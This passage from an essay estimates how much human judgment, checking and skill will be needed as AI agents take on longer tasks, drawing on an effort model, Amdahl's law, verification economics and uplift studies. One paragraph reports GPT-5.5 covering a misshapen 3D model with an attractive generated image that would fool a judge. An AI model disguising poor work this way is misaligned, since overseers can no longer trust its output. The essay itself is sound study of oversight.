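Training people only after a failure may be too late. If skill falls by a tenth each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start with about 1.37. It can also protect itself by delaying decisions or flagging more work as suspicious. If reviewers accepted wrongly flagging 20% of good work instead of 5%, the strong-checker organisation would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 21.5%.

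Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skill this way. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall. It measured how well doctors performed without AI, not whether clinics had chosen to train them less, so it supports the idea that skill fades more than it supports the economic explanation.

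This gives the company that He and colleagues studied a reason not to drop a review just because it rarely finds anything. Reviewers get practice when they read and discuss code, but probably not when they silently approve it. The company could use exercises instead, which might take much less time than reviewing every change. Either way, people would spend some hours judging work that a machine could have judged, so that they keep the ability to judge it themselves.

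### Judgment that people keep by law or choice

Some laws already require people to practise. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision to regain it. These rules keep people doing the work no matter how reliable the automation becomes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight, and this duty also covers people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

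These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will mostly require that people be able to oversee a system, without setting how many of its decisions they must judge. If the manager's shift planner counted as high-risk, she would need the training and authority to overrule it, but she wouldn't have to approve every shift. The law could keep her responsible for the system while the number of decisions she judges falls close to zero. Her firm might also have to spend more on training her, even if it saved time on approvals.

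Companies can also choose to keep decisions for people, and in November 2026 their leaders argued publicly about how far they should. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

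Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

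Amodei's distinction is useful because people can stop judging how a car brakes and still decide where cars may go. It is harder to apply when doing a task also sets policy. An AI system that plans shifts has to decide how much to favour parents over people who live far away, and if nobody reads the plan, that decision becomes the firm's policy. Wang and Altman's position leaves a similar question open, because a firm could keep a human in charge of every decision and still have half of them approved without comment.

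## Projecting the human part as AI improves

Records of past checking aren't enough to estimate how many reviewers a firm will need next year, so the firm also has to forecast how much AI work it will order and how much human effort each piece will take. If the amount of work grows while the effort per piece falls, total human effort will rise or fall depending on which changes faster.

### An equation for human effort

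*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model for such a forecast. It treats a task as a series of E small decisions. The *novelty fraction*, ν, is the share of decisions that a person must settle because the AI can't infer them from what it already knows. For example, an AI agent planning shifts can infer that nobody should be at two sites at once, but not whether parents should get first choice of the school holidays.

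A person puts effort into specifying what she wants, checking the output, correcting errors, and dividing the work into pieces that an agent can handle. If settling one new decision costs one unit of effort, her total effort is

H = (ν + v + c + d) × E

where v, c and d are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing.

A plan twice as long contains twice as many new decisions and twice as much output to review. Errors also build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person has to intervene every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be error-free, so a longer task needs proportionally more interventions.

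Liang assumes this proportional growth rather than finding it in data, and he calls the addition "essentially bookkeeping". If a fixed fraction of decisions needs a person and each of those takes the same effort, doubling the number of decisions doubles the human effort. In his simulations, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size, but the simulations follow the same rules, so almost no other result was possible. He also cites studies that fit the model, such as METR's finding that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down, but none measures how human effort changes as tasks get longer.

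He derives one less obvious result, that with a given agent, human effort is either proportional to task size or fixed, with nothing in between. That result is about giving the same agent bigger tasks, but as agents improve from year to year, all four costs can shrink gradually. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right instead of 99%, the 22 steps become 223, so it could do a task ten times as long with the same number of interventions.

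### Amdahl's law

Liang compares his model to a law about computers that Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a fraction p of a program can run on many processors at once and the rest has to run in sequence, N processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When 30% of a program has to run in sequence, ten processors make it 2.7 times as fast, a hundred make it 3.3 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 3.33 times as fast. In Liang's version, the agents are the processors and the novelty fraction is the part that has to run in sequence. If people must settle 30% of the decisions, adding agents can't remove that 30%.

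Adding people has limits too, because they have to keep their work consistent with one another's. In one of Liang's calculations, when agents make each person ten times as productive, the team size that finishes fastest falls from 100 people to 18, but the work still takes 55% as long as before, not 10%. He chose the inputs, so this is only an illustration.

The same logic applies when AI speeds up only part of a job. Code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, but Kwa (2026) concludes from this only that researchers' total output more than doubled. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

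If people were about to become a hard limit, it should show first at the AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The human part could still be large, because by Amdahl's law a doubling means only that the work AI hasn't sped up used to take at most half of the time.

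Amdahl's law is a poor guide to the long run, though. Adding processors doesn't change the part of a program that has to run in sequence, but the novelty fraction depends on what the agent knows. Once an agent has learned the firm's holiday rules, the decisions they cover are no longer new.

### When the assumptions fail

Liang lists five assumptions and what would follow if each were wrong.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Human effort as the task grows |
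| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions are separate and cost about the same | One general instruction settles many of them | Grows more slowly than the task |
| A decision either needs a person or doesn't | The agent guesses right 70% of the time | Still proportional, but smaller |
| Checking means looking at the output | A program can do the checking | The cost of checking can become fixed |
| The person knows what she wants | She finds out while seeing the work | Proportional at least, because she has to stay involved |
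| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It learns from her answers | Can grow very slowly |

The assumption about knowing what she wants could also fail if an agent pursued its own goals, because it would then need no instructions from her. Liang leaves that case out of the model.

He thinks learning during a task is the most likely way for his conclusion to fail. Suppose the t-th decision in a task has a 1/t chance of being new, so the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A task with 1,000 decisions would then contain about 7.5 new ones, and a task with 10,000 would contain about 9.8. If a constant 30% of decisions were new, the numbers would be 300 and 3,000.

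Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned in this way, because agents don't update their weights during a task. This seems too strict. If the manager says that a half-day at the dentist isn't sick leave, an agent can apply that answer to every later dentist appointment just by keeping it in its notes. She would still have to settle new kinds of questions. Real tasks probably contain both repeated and new questions, so her effort would grow, but more slowly than the task.

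The assumption about checking already fails in several fields. Lean can check a proof of any length, and in theory the amount a judge has to read in a debate grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

### One year ahead, in numbers

In one of Liang's simulations, for which he chose the inputs, the novelty fraction is 0.3 and checking takes 0.05 units of human effort per decision. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of new ones, even after a person has specified what she wants, so it averages 0.245 errors per decision. Each error takes two units to correct. Human effort per decision is therefore 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.84 units.

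A more capable agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of new ones right, and catches 80% of its own errors. It also needs less checking, at 0.02 units per decision. Human effort drops to 0.36 units per decision, even though the novelty fraction is still 0.3. Liang excludes the effort of dividing the work from both figures.

Suppose the manager uses the first agent this year for a shift plan with 100 decisions, and the better agent next year for a plan ten times as large. If the size of the tasks AI can do doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

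| Units of human effort | This year, 100 decisions | Next year, 1,000 decisions | Next year, if ν falls to 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specifying | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Checking | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Correcting | 49 | 39 | 7 |
| Total | 84 | 359 | 57 |

Her total effort rises to about 4.3 times this year's level if the novelty fraction stays at 0.3, and falls by about a third if it drops to 0.03. If each unit takes five minutes, she spends 7 hours this year, and next year she spends 30 hours in the first case or a little under 5 in the second. Her total stays the same if the novelty fraction falls to about 0.05.

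However, correcting errors is repair rather than judging. The human part of judging is closer to specifying and checking, which together take 35 units this year. Next year they take 320 units if the novelty fraction stays the same, and 50 if it falls to 0.03. Even in the second case, judging rises by more than 40%, and her total effort falls only because the agent makes fewer mistakes. To keep judging at 35 units, the novelty fraction would have to fall to 0.015.

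A falling novelty fraction alone also can't keep the total down for long. If tasks grew tenfold again in the following year and checking still took 0.02 units per decision, checking alone would take 200 units. Over several years, the total stays level only if the total human work per decision halves as often as the number of decisions doubles.

### How fast the tasks grow

The tenfold growth is uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues reported the 3.6-month doubling in November 2026, but task lengths used to grow more slowly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table applies each rate to Liang's two agents.

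| Doubling time | Growth of tasks in a year | Total effort if ν stays at 0.3 | ν that keeps total effort level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210 days | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 0.20 |
| 185 days | 3.9 times | 1.7 times | 0.17 |
| 135 days | 6.5 times | 2.8 times | 0.09 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 4.3 times | 0.05 |

To keep their total effort constant, people would need to settle a third fewer of the decisions at the slowest rate and more than 80% fewer at the fastest.

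The measured growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, but that matters little here because the error affects this year's figure and next year's in the same way.

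It is harder to know whether the trend will continue. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A task that is ten times longer may therefore contain more or fewer than ten times as many decisions that need a person.

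A firm also doesn't have to order the longest tasks AI can do. Time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, and few managers would hand over a year's staffing plan at that rate. If the manager's orders grew threefold while the frontier grew tenfold, her total effort would rise by less than 30%, even with the novelty fraction still at 0.3.

### How fast the novelty fraction falls

There is little direct evidence on the novelty fraction, so the best available figures measure something slightly different. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, the latter with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a rate of 41.3%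 for that model.

To convert these rates into error counts, suppose that a project fails if it contains any serious error and that errors are independent. A success rate of 2.5% then implies an average of 3.7 serious errors per project, and 41.3% implies 0.9, so errors per project fell to about a quarter of their earlier number in 13 months. That is fast, but slower than the tenfold yearly fall in cost per decision needed to balance tenfold growth in tasks.

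But freelance projects come with a brief, so the client has already specified much of what she wants, and many failures come from poor execution. The index is therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to correct errors than of how often an agent has to ask the client what she wants.

Work inside an organisation depends more on knowing what that organisation wants, and AI still falls short there. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two models in the title lead its general index of AI capabilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) looks at more original work and gives early evidence that AI can't yet automate it. These results suggest the novelty fraction is well above zero for such work, but a single round of tests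 can't show how fast it is falling.

The human share of judging AI work can fall quickly in one firm and hardly at all in another. A manager who orders the same report every month will soon have answered most of the questions that come up, but one who starts a different kind of project each month will keep meeting new questions, even with the same agent.

### Whether checking can get cheaper

Liang's checking cost matters more as tasks grow, and it is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Catalini and colleagues call the cost of verifying work "biologically bottlenecked", so they expect a widening "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. They divide work into four zones by how much it costs to automate and to verify. The manager's firm could illustrate the zones as follows.

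| Zone | Cost to automate | Checking | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Adding up absences |
| Runaway risk | Low | Unaffordable | A year's staffing plan for every site |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Persuading someone to work on Christmas Day |
| Pure tacit | High | Unaffordable | Building trust in a new team |

The problem arises in the runaway risk zone. Suppose a staffing plan is worth $500 to a firm and an agent can produce it for $2. Checking it properly would take $800 of the manager's time, so the plan isn't worth ordering if she insists on a proper check. If she uses it unread, the firm saves money, but employees bear much of the harm from bad shifts. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards using unchecked work, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the damage.

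Their claim about biology is partly right, because a person has a fixed number of hours and can read only so fast. But the time needed to check a piece of work also depends on how much of it the person has to read, and tools can greatly reduce that amount, as AI agents did in OpenAI's audit of programming tests and Lean does for long proofs.

Other limits on checking have little to do with biology. Catalini and colleagues include the time it takes to get feedback. A manager with a faster brain would still have to wait for August to find out whether the warehouse had enough staff. AI could help with this only if it learned to predict that outcome well. Verification could also become more expensive if the number of trained checkers fell.

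AI can also make its own work harder to check. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen 3D model of a bathroom, along with an attractive picture of the bathroom made by an image generator. A judge who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

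The gap can widen even while checking gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of producing a plan falls from $100 to $10 and the cost of checking it falls from $200 to $100. Checking goes from twice the cost of production to ten times, but people can now afford to check plans worth $150. So for a fixed set of tasks, people could verify more of the work every year while falling further behind what agents can produce.

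Catalini and colleagues also recommend large investments in monitoring tools, better training for people and reliable reference data, so that verification keeps pace with AI. This advice makes sense only if the limit on verification can be raised. They haven't shown that checking must improve more slowly than production, so their forecast is best read as a warning about what happens if it does.

### When cheaper prediction leads to more judging

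Liang assumes the size of the task is fixed, but firms order more work when it gets cheaper. An older economic argument by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb implies that this could raise the demand for human judgment. They treat prediction and judgment as possible complements, so cheaper prediction can make judgment more valuable, as cheaper cars make roads more valuable.

In the 2018 model, better prediction makes spotting hidden costs more valuable and spotting hidden benefits less valuable. If the machine's chance of revealing the conditions rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of spotting hidden costs rises by 80%, while the value of spotting hidden benefits falls by four fifths. Going from 0.9 to perfect prediction adds only another 11% to the value of spotting hidden costs. Because the increase per decision is limited, any large growth in judging has to come from people making more decisions.

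Whether total human effort grows then depends on how strongly demand responds. Liang's better agent cuts human effort per decision by a factor of about 2.3, so people spend more time in total only if the firm responds by ordering more than about 2.3 times as much work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes but more of them in total.

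According to Catalini and colleagues, later work by Agrawal and his co-authors models AI as a "bicycle for the mind", a tool that people steer and that is useful only with their judgment. Catalini and colleagues object that agents which plan and learn are taking over the judgment that people supply in such models. Both views can be right at different times. When predictions are easy to get, the manager's judgment becomes more valuable as long as nothing else can supply it. Once an agent can predict what she would decide about school holidays, it can supply that judgment too, and only her judgment on questions it can't predict becomes more valuable.

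### Measuring human time on a fixed task

Liang's four costs are hard to measure separately, but researchers can time all the human work on one task, then time it again with a better AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

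The two models came out roughly four months apart. If human time on a fixed task kept falling at that rate, it would fall about sixfold in a year. If the number of tasks also grew tenfold, total human time would still rise by about 70%, much less than in Liang's example, where the novelty fraction stays the same. But this is an extrapolation from a pilot with two models and one task, and a different task could give a very different answer. METR also publishes its research notes as unpolished updates that have had less review than its full posts.

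Active working time is also only a rough measure of time spent judging, because it includes thinking of ideas, writing instructions and reading output. Suppose that people with Opus 4.6 spent four of their eight hours judging its work. With Fable 5, a 1.8-times speed-up would cut the eight hours to about 4.4. If all the time saved came from other work, people would still judge for four hours, over 90% of the new total. If it came mainly from judging, they might need to judge for less than half an hour.

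The task needed unusually little judgment, because a program can measure how long a script takes to run and nobody had to decide what "better" meant. Someone still had to check that the faster script trained the model properly. The manager's staffing plan would be a harder test.

Time measurements become less reliable as people run more agents. METR warns in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that its measurements of time per task don't work well for developers who use several agents at once. An hour spent watching three agents doesn't divide neatly into three tasks. People also choose different work once they have AI, and some developers told METR (2026) that they picked tasks suited to AI's strengths.

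A fixed task can't capture that change. PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks* summarises METR's argument that AI's uplift is smallest for the speed of people's old tasks, larger for the value of their work, and largest for the speed of the new tasks they choose. The pilot is therefore a fair measure of progress on the same work, but it doesn't show how much judging people will have to do for the new work.

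More measurements would be affordable. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving people the same set of tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks that take about an hour each, a round would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a specialised field. METR (2026) suggests using software logs or screen recordings to track how people spend their time with AI. These records could separate the time spent checking from the rest.

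The manager could try this on a small scale. With each new agent, she could order the same shift plan and record how many decisions a person had to settle and the minutes spent checking and correcting. If 30 decisions in 100 needed a person in January and 12 did in July, the novelty fraction would be halving about every four and a half months. She would have to ask a colleague who manages similar teams to run the July trial, because she would already know what she wanted and would write it into her instructions before the agent could ask.
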